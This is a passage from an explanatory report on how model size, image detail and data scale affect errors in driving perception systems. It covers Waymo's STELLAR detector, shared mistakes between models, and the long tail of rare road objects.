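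Extra parameters helped most when there was little data. In the joint law of Rosenfeld and colleagues, by contrast, a given increase in parameters removes the same amount of error at any data size. The length of training may explain the difference. At 1,024 examples per step, 51.2 million examples take exactly 50,000 steps, the length of the full pre-training run, so a smaller dataset probably meant a shorter run. Larger models learn more from each example, as Zhai and colleagues found for photographs, so their lead over smaller models would be biggest early in training.

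The researchers offer two explanations for why the results don't follow a straight line. One is the model's design. Only the backbone grew, so the fixed sensor networks make up a larger share of the small models than of the large ones, which distorts the curve. These networks could also limit the large models directly, because a bigger backbone cannot recover detail that the camera network has discarded.

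Li and colleagues' other explanation is that the automatic labels contain errors and that driving is repetitive, so a new recording often adds little even if it comes from a different street. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning with Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2025) supports the point about repetition. It describes a lidar model that learns from unlabeled frames before it learns to detect objects. The model did slightly worse after pre-training on one million frames than on 500,000, and the paper suggests that many of the frames were nearly the same. Label errors cannot be the cause, because pre-training uses no labels. Li and colleagues did not test either of their explanations, for instance by repeating a run with cleaner labels or more varied streets.

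They also found that, for a fixed compute budget, a smaller model trained on more data beat a larger model trained on less. The best results came from the largest dataset they tested, so the ideal amount of data for these models may be well above 51 million examples. Baniodeh and colleagues, by contrast, did find a power law in compute for models that predict how road users will move.

### Vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists

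Li and colleagues tested whether lower loss meant better detection by fine-tuning three of the models on the Waymo Open Dataset without the human-labeled middle stage. The table gives each model's L2 APH on part of the validation set. The last row, calculated from these scores, shows how much of the second model's shortfall from 100 the third model eliminated.

| Parameters | Overall | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
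|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 47.8 | 52.8 | 46.2 | 44.5 |
| 96 million | 71.5 | 76.3 | 66.8 | 71.6 |
| 483 million | 78.3 | 81.7 | 75.1 | 78.2 |
| Reduction in shortfall, 96 to 483 million | 24% | 23% | 25% | 23% |

All three classes improved at both steps, and they improved at almost the same rate between the two larger models. Pedestrians were the weakest class throughout.

Model size is probably not the only reason scores rise so much between 25 and 96 million parameters. The smallest STELLAR model copies the backbone settings of the original SWFormer, which Sun, Tan and colleagues trained on the Waymo Open Dataset alone, with three frames of lidar. The original scored 70.6 for vehicles and 71.1 for pedestrians on the full validation set, far above the small STELLAR model's 52.8 and 46.2 in the table. Its pedestrian score is also higher than that of the 96-million-parameter model.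 The original went through the training scenes 128 times, while STELLAR's fine-tuning covers them about 16 times, so the small model may have needed longer training. The step from 96 to 483 million parameters is a safer guide to the effect of size, though too little training could affect it too.

For pedestrians, that step lowered the shortfall from 33.2 to 24.9 points while the number of parameters grew about fivefold. If the shortfall followed a power law with no floor, its exponent would be

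b = ln(33.2 / 24.9) / ln(483 / 96) ≈ 0.18.

At that rate, halving the shortfall takes about 50 times as many parameters. Cutting it to a tenth, which would raise the pedestrian score to 97.5, takes 10^(1/b), or roughly 400,000, times as many, which would mean a model of about 200 trillion parameters.

The calculation illustrates how slowly performance improves when the exponent is small, but it is not a forecast. A power law can always be fitted to two data points, and the result is very sensitive to them. The factor would be about 80,000 if the largest model had scored one point higher on pedestrians, and about three million if it had scored one point lower. The models also shared the same pre-training data, although the compute results favour adding data over adding parameters. A developer who increased both would expect faster progress.

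False detections, wrong headings and badly placed boxes also lower APH, so the shortfall is not a miss rate. The share of pedestrians a car would miss at its chosen detection threshold could be much lower than 24.9%, and could fall faster or more slowly as model size increases.

With all three training stages, the largest model scored 80.2 on the full validation set, 3.1 points above the best earlier detector that used up to four frames. Most of this gain came from cyclists, whose score was 6.3 points above the previous best, compared with 1.8 for vehicles and 1.1 for pedestrians. The overall gain therefore overstates the progress on pedestrians. The public dataset contains only about 620 individual cyclists, compared with 23,000 pedestrians, so Waymo's private recordings probably supplied cyclist examples that the public data lacked, while pedestrian examples were already plentiful.

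STELLAR scored 81.8 on the separate test set. The map-based detector from Fu and colleagues, which also had large-scale pre-training on Waymo's recordings, scored 81.6.

### Strollers, animals and traffic cones

The Waymo Open Dataset covers only common kinds of road user, so Li and colleagues used an internal dataset to test unusual objects, including strollers, animals and traffic cones. Mean average precision improved by 5.5% when the model grew from 25 to 96 million parameters, and by 7.9% when it grew from 96 to 483 million. The paper does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative changes, and it gives no scores for individual classes.

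For rare classes, the second increase in model size brought a larger gain than the first, whereas for common classes it brought a much smaller one. Models may need to be bigger before added size helps them detect rare objects. However, the smallest model did poorly on the common classes, which makes the comparison unreliable, and three model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

On a stricter internal test of rare and hard cases, the 483-million-parameter model had a 25% lower error rate than the 96-million-parameter model across several precision and recall measures. This is good evidence that the larger model improved on more than easy objects. The reduction is about the same as for the common classes in the table, so scale did not close the gap between the difficult cases and the rest.

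Three quarters of those errors remained after a fivefold increase in model size. The effect on safety depends on the starting error rate, which the paper does not report. A 25% reduction could be a fall from 4% to 3% or from 40% to 30%. The result also pools many kinds of case, and a model could improve a great deal on cones and hardly at all on children in strollers. The benchmark does not address long-tail questions such as how often a fleet meets these objects and how many examples of each a model needs.

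### Teaching a model small enough for a car

Large detectors can be too slow for driving. Fu and colleagues measured 245 milliseconds per frame for their enlarged SWFormer without map inputs and 452 milliseconds with them. At ten frames per second, the system has 100 milliseconds to process each frame. At 50 km/h, a car covers more than six metres in 452 milliseconds. The original SWFormer took 43 milliseconds, or 20 with specially optimized code. The enlarged version lacks those optimizations, so optimizing its code could remove some of the difference.

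Waymo distills its largest "teacher" models into smaller ones because the teachers are too big to make decisions on the vehicle in real time, according to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025).

Li and colleagues tested this by training the 25-million-parameter model, the student, to reproduce the heatmaps of their best model, the teacher. A human label marks an object as present or absent, but a heatmap can give a half-hidden pedestrian a value of 0.4 to indicate weak evidence. The student trained for 160,000 steps on the heatmaps and then for 40,000 on human labels. Its overall L2 APH was 4.7% higher than that of an identical model trained for all 200,000 steps on human labels. The paper again does not specify whether the percentage means points or relative change. If the comparison model scored 70, the gain would be 4.7 points in the first case and 3.3 points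 in the second.

Some of the benefit of scale can therefore reach a model with about a twentieth of the parameters. It is unclear how much of that benefit is a reduction in dangerous errors, because the researchers published only the overall figure for the student. A small model has less capacity to learn unusual objects, so it may lose the teacher's gains on strollers while keeping those on cars. It may also copy the teacher's mistakes. The student's results on rare objects would matter most for safety, since that is the kind of model that runs in the vehicle.

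### Distance, duration and confidence

The paper reports scores by distance only for the 96-million-parameter model. Its L2 APH was 86.5 for objects within 30 metres and 74.7 for those between 30 and 50 metres, so its shortfall from a perfect score of 100 nearly doubled. Without the same figures for the other sizes, readers cannot tell whether the extra parameters mainly improved the detection of nearby pedestrians or of distant cars. The paper's example images show the largest model detecting a pedestrian at a crossing whom the smaller one missed, and more accurate boxes at long range after training on more data, but these are selected examples and therefore weak evidence. The paper also does not rank misses by severity.

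L2 APH also scores each frame separately, so many brief gaps in detection can give the same score as a few long ones. The dataset labels each object with a consistent identity across frames, so researchers could measure how long each gap lasts for models of different sizes.

Average precision (AP) also does not measure whether a detector's confidence scores are well calibrated, because it depends on their order and very little on their values. If a detector halved every score, its AP would hardly change, but a car that ignores detections below a fixed threshold would start to discard real objects. A larger model could thus improve on the benchmark while its confidence became a worse guide for the planner. Li and colleagues compared the detector's boxes with labels on recorded scenes and did not connect the detector to a planner, so the experiment provides no data on braking, near misses or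 crashes.

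## Mistakes that remain in the largest models

Larger models usually make fewer errors, but the errors that remain can also be of a different kind. If extra scale mainly removes harmless confusions, serious errors will make up a growing share of those left. A model's true accuracy is also higher than its score if many of its remaining "errors" are wrong labels in the test.

### Faulty labels, near-misses and serious mistakes

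ImageNet gives each photograph a single correct label, even when it shows several objects. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) checked by hand every apparent mistake of a three-billion-parameter classifier trained on the same private Google collection that Zhai and colleagues used. The model's error rate was 10.5% when only one label per image was accepted. It was 3.7%, or 676 apparent mistakes, on about 20,000 images for which earlier reviewers had recorded several acceptable labels where needed.

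Five reviewers checked these cases and discussed any disagreements. In 298 of the cases, the model's answer was correct, the case was unclear or the original label was faulty. For example, a picture of an unbaked bagel was labelled "dough", and a model called it a bagel. The other 378 cases were real mistakes, which gives an error rate of 2.1%. The 9% error floor that Zhai and colleagues fitted for similar classifiers may therefore be largely due to faults in the test.

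The reviewers called a mistake major if it would be obvious to a person who understands the classes, such as labeling dough as a jigsaw puzzle. Confusing two breeds of large white dog was minor. Major mistakes made up 40.7% of the 378 real mistakes, or about 154 images, which is less than 1% of the test. For a second leading classifier, Greedy Soups, the share was 35.7%. Two models are too few to show whether this share falls as accuracy rises.

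About 78% of the first model's mistakes were confusions between similar things. Some of these involved objects that have no ImageNet class, such as a chinchilla that the model labeled a hamster. In another 14%, the surroundings may have caused the error. For example, the model applied the label "desktop computer" to a desk with a monitor and a mouse but no computer. The remaining 8% involved unusual examples of their class.

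Relying on surroundings is hazardous in driving, because a model that expects pedestrians at crossings may overlook one on a motorway. The danger of a mistake also does not always match how obvious it is. A 30 sign looks similar to an 80 sign, but a car that reads it as 80 will drive much too fast.

Small and large models may also make different mistakes when they describe a scene. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares two VLMs, one with 500 million parameters and one with seven billion. The small model's wrong captions more often left out important objects, while the large model's more often mentioned the objects but got their colour, number or relation to other things wrong. For a car, leaving out a pedestrian is usually worse than getting the colour of their coat wrong. However, the large model's captions were slightly less accurate overall. The two models also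 come from different developers, so size may not be the cause of the differences.

### A law for model size and image detail

A VLM converts an image into visual tokens, which are lists of numbers that each describe a small part of the picture. Its language model then processes the tokens together with the question. More tokens can preserve finer detail but require more computation.

Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, measured how errors depend on both the size of the language model and the number of tokens. They tested 26 public VLMs from two families, QwenVL and InternVL, whose language models have one to 72 billion parameters. The models answered about 3,200 multiple-choice questions on high-resolution images, including street scenes, charts and satellite photographs. The researchers resized each image to several lengths between 224 and 2,048 pixels on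 the longer side. They also tested one set of 8K images at 4,096 pixels. They then fitted the law

L(N, R) = e∞ + A/N^α + B/R^β,

where L is the share of wrong answers, N is the number of parameters in the language model, R is the number of visual tokens and e∞ is the error floor. The form is the same as in the joint law of Rosenfeld and colleagues, with visual tokens in place of training examples. Here, however, the models have finished training, and the law describes how they perform in use. Because the terms add, a larger language model cannot make up for detail that the tokens have lost.

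The law accounts for about 90% of the variation in error across 650 combinations of model, test and image size, and is typically off by four percentage points. A formula that multiplies the two terms fits worse, with 53% more squared error. The size term may also include the effects of image encoder and training, which often differ between smaller and larger models in a series.

For QwenVL, the median token exponent β is 0.17, so halving the part of the error that depends on tokens takes about 60 times as many tokens. The researchers could not estimate β reliably for most InternVL models. InternVL cuts an image into tiles according to the image's shape, and for 70% of questions an image 2,048 pixels long produced the same number of tiles as one 224 pixels long.

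In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues kept the model size at eight billion parameters and raised only the number of tokens. On questions about tiny details in crowded scenes, accuracy rose by 30 percentage points for an InternVL model and 42 for a QwenVL model. A more detailed input may therefore be enough to correct some mistakes that seem to require a larger model. Missing a distant pedestrian who covers a few pixels is a likely example, although the test did not measure pedestrian detection.

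### Questions that stay wrong at every tested scale

Average error can fall steadily with scale while accuracy on some questions hardly improves. Zhao and colleagues therefore tracked accuracy on each question across all the model and image sizes in each of five model series, which gave 19,890 trajectories. Average accuracy was above 90% in 20.0% of the trajectories, between 20% and 90% in 49.4%, and below 20% in 30.7%. Questions in the 20% to 90% range gained most from scale.

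The models usually, but not always, answered these 30.7% of questions incorrectly. Random guessing among five options would be right 20% of the time, so the models did worse than chance on many of these questions. Something in the image or the question must have led them to a particular wrong answer.

The smallest models alone do not explain the low averages. In a subset of 15,830 trajectories suited to a closer comparison, 5,392 were mostly wrong. In the highest quarter of compute, 85% of these still had an accuracy below 20%, and only 7% reached 50%. Between the lowest and the highest quarter of compute, the probability assigned to the correct answer rose by more than five percentage points in 32% of the mostly wrong trajectories and fell by more than five in 28%.

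The researchers also used a stricter definition, which required both poor performance at high compute and almost no response to scale. Between 8% and 10% of trajectories met it, depending on how the researchers allowed for guessing. Other cut-offs gave between 3.5% and 18%. The 30.7% figure therefore counts questions that the tested models mostly fail, including many on which performance changes with scale.

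A larger model, or one that can reason at length or zoom in on part of the image, might still solve some of these questions. The largest language model in the study had 72 billion parameters, the newest series dates from 2025, and the models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning. Faulty answer keys could also make some questions look impossible, as the review of ImageNet labels suggests.

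### The skill a question requires

Zhao and colleagues also sorted the questions by scene and required skill, and fitted a separate law to each combination with enough data. The table gives the average fitted floor for each skill.

| Skill | Average error floor |
|---|---|
| Reading text | 0.1% |
| Identifying objects | 4.4% |
| Judging spatial relations | 21.3% |
| Reasoning about the scene | 22.8% |
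| Counting | 25.0% |
| Recognizing attributes such as colour | 43.2% |

Skill explained about 37% of the variation between floors, and the type of scene explained about 8%. The difference is uncertain, because the type of scene explained more than skill in nearly a fifth of the analyses repeated on resampled images. A language model assigned the categories, and the researchers then inspected them.

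In driving scenes, the fitted error floor was 54% for counting and 40% for recognizing attributes, while the other four skills averaged about 7%. These results are encouraging for identifying objects, the skill closest to a detector's task, but less so for a system that must tell whether a brake light is on or how many children are waiting at the kerb. The floors are extrapolations for general-purpose VLMs, and a model trained on millions of labeled street scenes could do much better.

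### Measuring whether two models make the same mistakes

All five model series gave mostly wrong answers to 17.95% of the questions that Zhao and colleagues tested. If each series had failed on its own random 30.7% of the questions, all five would have failed on about 0.3% of them (0.307⁵). The series therefore shared far more failures than chance would produce.

Comparing two models fairly requires a correction for accuracy. Two models that are each right 95% of the time will agree on at least 90% of images, even if they never make the same mistake. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare people's judgments. They call the result error consistency:

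κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Agreement is the share of images on which two models are both right or both wrong. If their errors are independent and their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

For example, if two models each get 10 of 100 images wrong, their expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The value of κ then depends on how many of their ten mistakes they share.

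| Images that both models get wrong | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | −0.11 |
| 1 | 82% | 0 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 100% | 1 |

For models with equal error rates, κ is the same as the correlation ρ in the earlier formula for the joint failure of two systems, so that formula can be used to estimate the overlap in the VLM study. All five series mostly fail the same 17.95% of questions, so any two share at least those failures. If each series fails 30.7% of questions, the correlation between two of them is at least (0.1795 − 0.307²) / (0.307 × 0.693), or about 0.4. Faulty answer keys would inflate this estimate. The five series also belong to only two families, so models from unrelated developers might overlap less.

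### Models compared with each other and with people

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to 16 convolutional networks, then the standard design for image classifiers, all trained on ImageNet. They tested the networks on ordinary photographs and on altered images, such as line drawings and silhouettes. On the altered images, the networks agreed with each other more than people did. The highest κ, 0.793 on line drawings, was between two networks of different designs, with 121 and 18 layers. The researchers warned that combining several networks might bring less benefit than developers hoped.

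A year later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 52 models and 17 sets of altered images. The models differed in design and training method, and their training sets ranged from one million to about one billion images. Most still made mistakes similar to one another's. On sketches, however, some models with very large training sets made more human-like errors, and a few agreed with people more than with standard models.

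Newer models do not consistently become more like people as they become more accurate. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on visual grouping, the way a viewer organizes shapes and colours into wholes. One task was to name the object in each of 80 black silhouettes. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the ten people who saw the same pictures, but only four of these matched the average error consistency between two people, which was 0.49. Across all 45 models, the more accurate ones tended to make slightly more human-like errors (a rank correlation of 0.38), so the paper's title describes only part of the result. Among the open VLMs, however, every model that beat human accuracy made less human-like errors than LLaVA-1.5-7B, which did not reach human accuracy.

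Very large models still make different mistakes from people. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, list an error consistency with people of 0.26 for ViT-22B, a classifier with 22 billion parameters, compared with 0.43 between people. OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 rose from 0.28 to 0.37 when the researchers blurred its input images, although its accuracy fell from 78% to 72%. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because a model that makes almost no mistakes cannot share many of the mistakes that people make. Its error consistency with people therefore approaches zero as its accuracy approaches 100%.

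Differences between a model's errors and a person's can be an advantage when the person checks the model's work. A radiologist and the software may each catch tumours that the other misses. These differences can also be a problem for a driver who supervises an automated car, because the car may fail in scenes that look easy to the driver.

### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose a car has two detectors that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and the car reacts if either detector reports the pedestrian. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same pedestrian once in a million. If a tenth of each detector's misses are shared, both miss the same pedestrian about once in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often.

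In this case κ is about 0.10, far below the correlations in the tests above. The table shows what higher values would mean for the same two detectors.

| Correlation between misses | Both detectors miss | Improvement over one detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 times |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 10,000 | 10 times |
| 0.4 | about 1 in 2,500 | 2.5 times |
| 0.6 | about 1 in 1,700 | 1.7 times |

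The last two rows use the estimate from the VLM study and the correlation that Gottschalk and colleagues measured between small image classifiers. Neither comes from driving detectors, whose overlap could be lower or higher.

Improving both detectors may help less than their individual scores suggest. Out of 10,000 pedestrians, each detector in the example misses ten, one of which is shared. If larger models halve each detector's nine unshared misses, its total falls from 10 to 5.5. The joint miss rate stays at about one in 10,000 because both detectors still miss the same pedestrian, and the correlation between their misses rises from 0.10 to 0.18.

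Evidence is mixed on whether models share their remaining mistakes as they scale. Vasudevan and colleagues cite earlier research in which the mistakes of more accurate ImageNet models were typically a subset of those of less accurate ones. This pattern would leave a shared set of hard images, and their own review found 68 images on which several leading models made major mistakes. But they also cite studies in which training on larger and more varied datasets made models' mistakes more diverse. More data could therefore reduce the overlap even if a larger model trained on the same data does not.

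Language models show a less favourable pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices would match 33% of the time. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers. The result may be relevant to VLMs, which contain language models, but the study did not measure mistakes in vision.

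### Whether different data and sensors solve the problem

Developers can reply that a well-designed car uses dissimilar detectors, which can have different training data and sensors, so that a weakness in one is less likely to affect the other.

There is some evidence that models' errors overlap less when their training data differs. In the 2021 tests, Geirhos and colleagues found that training data seemed to affect the overlap more than network design did. Two copies of the same network trained on very different images made much less similar errors than two different networks trained on the same images. The researchers suggest that models trained on similar data learn the same shortcuts, such as recognizing an object by its usual background.

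The networks that Gottschalk and colleagues tested, however, shared many errors despite different training data. The results may be compatible if it matters how much the training sets differ. Geirhos and colleagues compared a training set of ordinary photographs with one of photographs repainted in the style of artworks. Two sets of recordings from the same cities would differ much less, and both might lack the same unusual vehicles.

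Models that learn from different recordings can also make the same errors if their labels come from the same source. If a company trained both a camera detector and a lidar detector on labels from one automatic labeler like Waymo's, any kind of object that the labeler regularly missed would be unlabeled in both training sets.

The argument for combining different sensors rests mainly on physics. Lidar works in the dark and radar works through fog, so darkness and fog should cause fewer shared misses than they would with two cameras. But all the sensors can still miss a child hidden behind a parked van, and all the models can miss an object that was rare in their training data. A system that merges all its sensor data in one network, as Waymo's STELLAR does, can also lose a pedestrian in that network even when several sensors have detected them.

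The experiments by Geirhos, Gottschalk and their colleagues compared models that all received ordinary images, so they do not show how much using different sensors reduces the overlap in errors. A developer could measure this by running separate camera, lidar and radar detectors on the same labeled pedestrians and counting the pedestrians that all three miss. If all three missed one pedestrian in 10,000, a test with a million different pedestrians would find about 100 such misses. Successive frames of the same pedestrian would not count as separate cases.

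## Rare objects and situations

Wheelchairs, loose horses and fallen ladders each appear in very few driving images, but there are so many kinds of rare object and situation, which researchers call the long tail, that together they make up a notable share of what a fleet encounters. Li and colleagues found that larger versions of Waymo's detector did better on rare classes. But a model of any size needs examples to learn from, and random recording collects examples of rare things slowly.

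### Why rarity slows learning

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) analyses about the simplest learner possible, which memorizes the right answer for every situation in its training data and fails on all others. Its error is therefore the probability that the next situation is new.

Let θᵢ be the probability of situation i. The learner fails on it after n random examples if none of them contained it, which has probability (1 − θᵢ)ⁿ, and it then comes up, which has probability θᵢ. The expected error is the sum over all situations:

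Eₙ = Σᵢ θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)ⁿ.

The chance that a given situation is still missing from the data falls quickly once the number of images, n, passes 1/θ, where θ is the situation's frequency. An object that appears in one of 10 million images has a 37% chance of being absent from 10 million random images, but less than a 1% chance of being absent from 50 million. The combined probability of all missing situations falls slowly because many even rarer situations are always still missing.

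Hutter assumed that the i-th commonest situation has a probability proportional to i^(−(1+α)), which is known as a Zipf distribution. The smaller α is, the more of the total lies in rare situations. A rough version of the derivation takes three steps:

1. After n examples, the learner has probably seen most situations with a probability above 1/n and few of those below it.
2. The boundary lies at the rank k where k^(−(1+α)) ≈ 1/n, so k ≈ n^(1/(1+α)).
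3. The probabilities of all situations beyond rank k add up to an amount proportional to k^(−α), which equals n^(−α/(1+α)).

The error therefore follows a power law with exponent α/(1+α). With α = 1 the exponent is 1/2, so a tenfold cut in error takes 100 times as much data.

| α | Exponent | Data needed to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 32 times |
| 1 | 0.50 | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1,000 times |
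| 0.1 | 0.09 | 100 billion times |

Hutter did not estimate α for street scenes, so the table can't be used to calculate how much driving data a developer needs. A power law in real data also doesn't prove that rare situations cause it. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) refers to another derivation, from kernel regression, in which the exponent comes from the structure of the function to be learned.

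### What the simple learner leaves out

Hutter's learner does not generalize from one situation to another, so 1,000 images of deer would not help it recognize elk. Hutter calls the learner totally unrealistic as a model of deep learning, but argues that it captures a true reason for the observed scaling laws.

Grouping similar situations into cells can relax the assumption, because an example of one situation then covers its whole cell. If deer, elk and moose share a cell, their probabilities add up and the first useful example arrives sooner. The formula still holds, with cells in place of situations, as long as the cells stay fixed. Hutter thinks it more plausible that they change as the dataset grows, which would change the exponent too. Generalizing in this way can also be dangerous, for example when a detector groups a person lying on the road with rubbish bags.

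The learner needs only one example of each situation, which is unrealistically few. If a network needed 1,000 examples of an object that appears in one of 10 million images, collecting them would take 10 billion random images. At ten frames per second, that is about 278,000 hours of video from one camera, compared with the 169,000 hours of driving that Li and colleagues had for Waymo's detector.

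Even this estimate is optimistic because successive frames show the same object. If each encounter lasts five seconds, it yields 50 nearly identical images, so collecting 1,000 separate encounters requires 500 billion images.

### Concept frequency in web images

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how accuracy depends on the number of training examples. They counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets appeared in five public collections of captioned images. An image counted only if its caption mentioned the concept and an automatic tagger detected it in the picture. They then tested 34 models trained on these collections, including ten CLIP models.

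The CLIP models' accuracy on a concept rose by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of training examples showing it. The trend also held for models trained without the 50 million images most similar to the tests, and for models trained only on synthetic images.

This is a correlation across concepts, and common concepts may also be easier to recognize. The study did not vary a single concept's frequency on its own. Still, the result held across enough models and datasets to make learning a concept from one example look unrealistic for networks of this kind.

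More than two-thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the collections. The same concepts tended to be rare in each collection, even though their makers had gathered and filtered them differently. The correlation between the collections' concept frequencies ranged from 0.63 to 0.97. Two models trained on different web collections may therefore do poorly on the same concepts.

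Udandarao and colleagues collected 130,000 images of 290 of the least frequent concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on these images than on ImageNet. Some of that gap probably arises because similar species are hard to tell apart even with plenty of examples. The gap was smaller for larger models. Among these, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

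### From ten billion to 100 billion images

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a much larger dataset helps with rare content. The Google DeepMind team gathered 100 billion image-text pairs from the web and drew random subsets of one billion and ten billion. Every model trained on 100 billion examples in total, so the smallest set was used 100 times and the largest once. This kept training compute equal and isolated the effect of more varied data.

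The table gives the error rates of the paper's largest model, which has about 600 million parameters. Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of household items from around the world.

| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming ImageNet objects | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Finding the caption for a COCO photograph | 48.6% | 42.0% | 42.5% |
| Naming Dollar Street objects | 50.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% |
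| Naming landmarks worldwide | 48.1% | 40.1% | 38.8% |
| Locating a Dollar Street photograph | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |

Increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion image-text pairs made a statistically significant difference on tests of cultural diversity but not on common benchmarks. Performance also improved more for languages with little text on the web than for widely used ones, and this difference in improvement grew with model size.

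The benefit of increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs depended on the task. Common benchmarks barely improved, with a gain of 0.7 points on ImageNet. Identifying where a photograph was taken improved by 5.4 points, but naming objects in Dollar Street improved by only 1.2. Naming objects is closer to what a perception model does, so the smaller gain is the more relevant one.

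When the researchers used a CLIP model to keep only the five billion best-matched English image-text pairs, results improved on the common benchmarks but got worse on cultural diversity. A filter that removes odd-looking images can also remove rare content. In another experiment, the researchers raised the share of seven rare languages, which together made up 0.8% of the data, to 1% each. Performance improved considerably on those languages and fell slightly on common ones.

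### How rare objects are in driving data

*SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) counted rare objects in 423,798 images from 11 public driving datasets. It covered 90 classes, including wheelchairs, strollers, deer, excavators, firefighters and open car doors. Human annotators spent eight months inspecting every image.

Each of the 30 rarest classes appeared in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images, or less than one in 1,380, and some appeared in fewer than 50. Only one of the 11 datasets contained all 90 classes, so a developer who relied on any other would have had no examples of some classes. The classes include only things that somebody thought to list, and even the rarest are far more common than the one-in-10-million object above.

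The annotators spent an average of more than a minute on each image. At that rate, labeling 10 billion images would take about 170 million hours. Developers therefore need software that searches unlabeled recordings for likely examples, and Embacher and colleagues tested how well current models do this. Each model ranked all the test images by how well they matched a description such as "pedestrian with sticks or crutches". The best model averaged 14.3%, on a scale where 100% means that every correct image ranked above all the others.

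Some searches returned related but wrong images. A query for medical staff brought up ambulances, and a query for cows brought up warning signs with a cow on them. Search also worked much less well for small objects, which include distant hazards and debris that a car needs to spot early. One model scored 13.5% for the largest third of objects and 1.5% for the smallest third.

Search can still be useful despite the low average. The average drops for every image a model ranks too low, but a developer may need only a few hundred good examples. In one search for open car boots, 44 of the top 50 images were correct.

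### Rare events in dashcam video

*Beyond the Beep* (Goldshmidt, Scott et al., 2026) describes BADAS-2.0, a model from the dashcam company Nexar that predicts whether the filming car is about to crash. Its predecessor, BADAS-1.0, was trained on about 40,000 labeled videos, few of which showed animals or intersections at night. To find more of these scenes, the researchers ran the old model over millions of unlabeled drives and sent the clips it rated as risky to human reviewers. They also searched Nexar's map-based archive for underrepresented scenes such as animal crossings. This raised the number of labeled videos to 178,500.

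The team tested the models on 888 clips in ten groups. The table shows early-warning recall, the share of events the model warned about beforehand.

| Group | BADAS-1.0, 300 million parameters | BADAS-2.0, 300 million | BADAS-2.0, 86 million | BADAS-2.0, 22 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 66.1% | 78.9% | 73.4% | 67.0% |
| Infrastructure | 68.8% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 87.5% |
| Pedestrians | 94.9% | 93.7% | 94.9% | 87.3% |
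| Cyclists | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Intersections | 94.4% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| All ten groups | 85.5% | 91.3% | 89.9% | 85.5% |

Animals were the hardest group for every version, and their results fell by the most percentage points when the model shrank, from 78.9% to 67.0%. However, misses rose proportionally less for animals (a little over half) than across all groups (about two-thirds), and they doubled for pedestrians. The percentage-point drop was largest for animals because so many of those events were already difficult.

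The old and new large models have the same number of parameters, so the new model's 12.8-point gain on animals comes mostly from the data, though the team also changed some training settings. With the new data, going from 22 to 300 million parameters added 11.9 points. The new 22-million-parameter model did slightly better on animals than the old large model, which has nearly 14 times as many parameters. Using the larger model as a teacher and training further on unlabeled driving video helped the small model.

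Rarity may not be the main reason animals are hard to detect in time. Goldshmidt and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to animals that enter the road with almost no warning, which no amount of training data can change. The groups are also small. The percentages for animals are consistent with a test of 109 events, of which the largest model caught 86 and the smallest 73.

### Random or chosen examples

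Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on street-walking videos to plan walking routes for delivery robots. In *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation*, they directly compare the effects of continuing its training with different kinds of extra data. "Hard" episodes are the roughly 5% on which the original model made its largest errors. The table gives the average distance between the planned path and the path the person took.

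| Extra training data | All test episodes | Hard test episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 cm | 28.6 cm |
| Random episodes | 9.1 cm | 27.7 cm |
| Hard episodes | 12.1 cm | 23.0 cm |
| Hard and random episodes | 9.3 cm | 21.7 cm |

Random data reduced the error on hard episodes by 3%, and hard data reduced it by 20%. Hard data alone made the model worse overall, probably because it lost some of what it had learned about ordinary streets. The mixture avoided this and also gave the best result on hard episodes.

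Only 24% of the hard episodes were among the rarest 5% by their combination of objects and movement. That is about five times the share expected by chance, but a developer who collected only rare scenes would still miss most of the model's weak points.

Driving studies have similar findings. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), by Zheng and colleagues, found that a small increase in rare data can considerably improve performance in the corresponding scenarios. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarizes the result as showing that adding rare scenarios was more effective than sampling at random. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) also recommends targeted collection, because the benefit of more data varies between manoeuvres.

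### Synthetic examples

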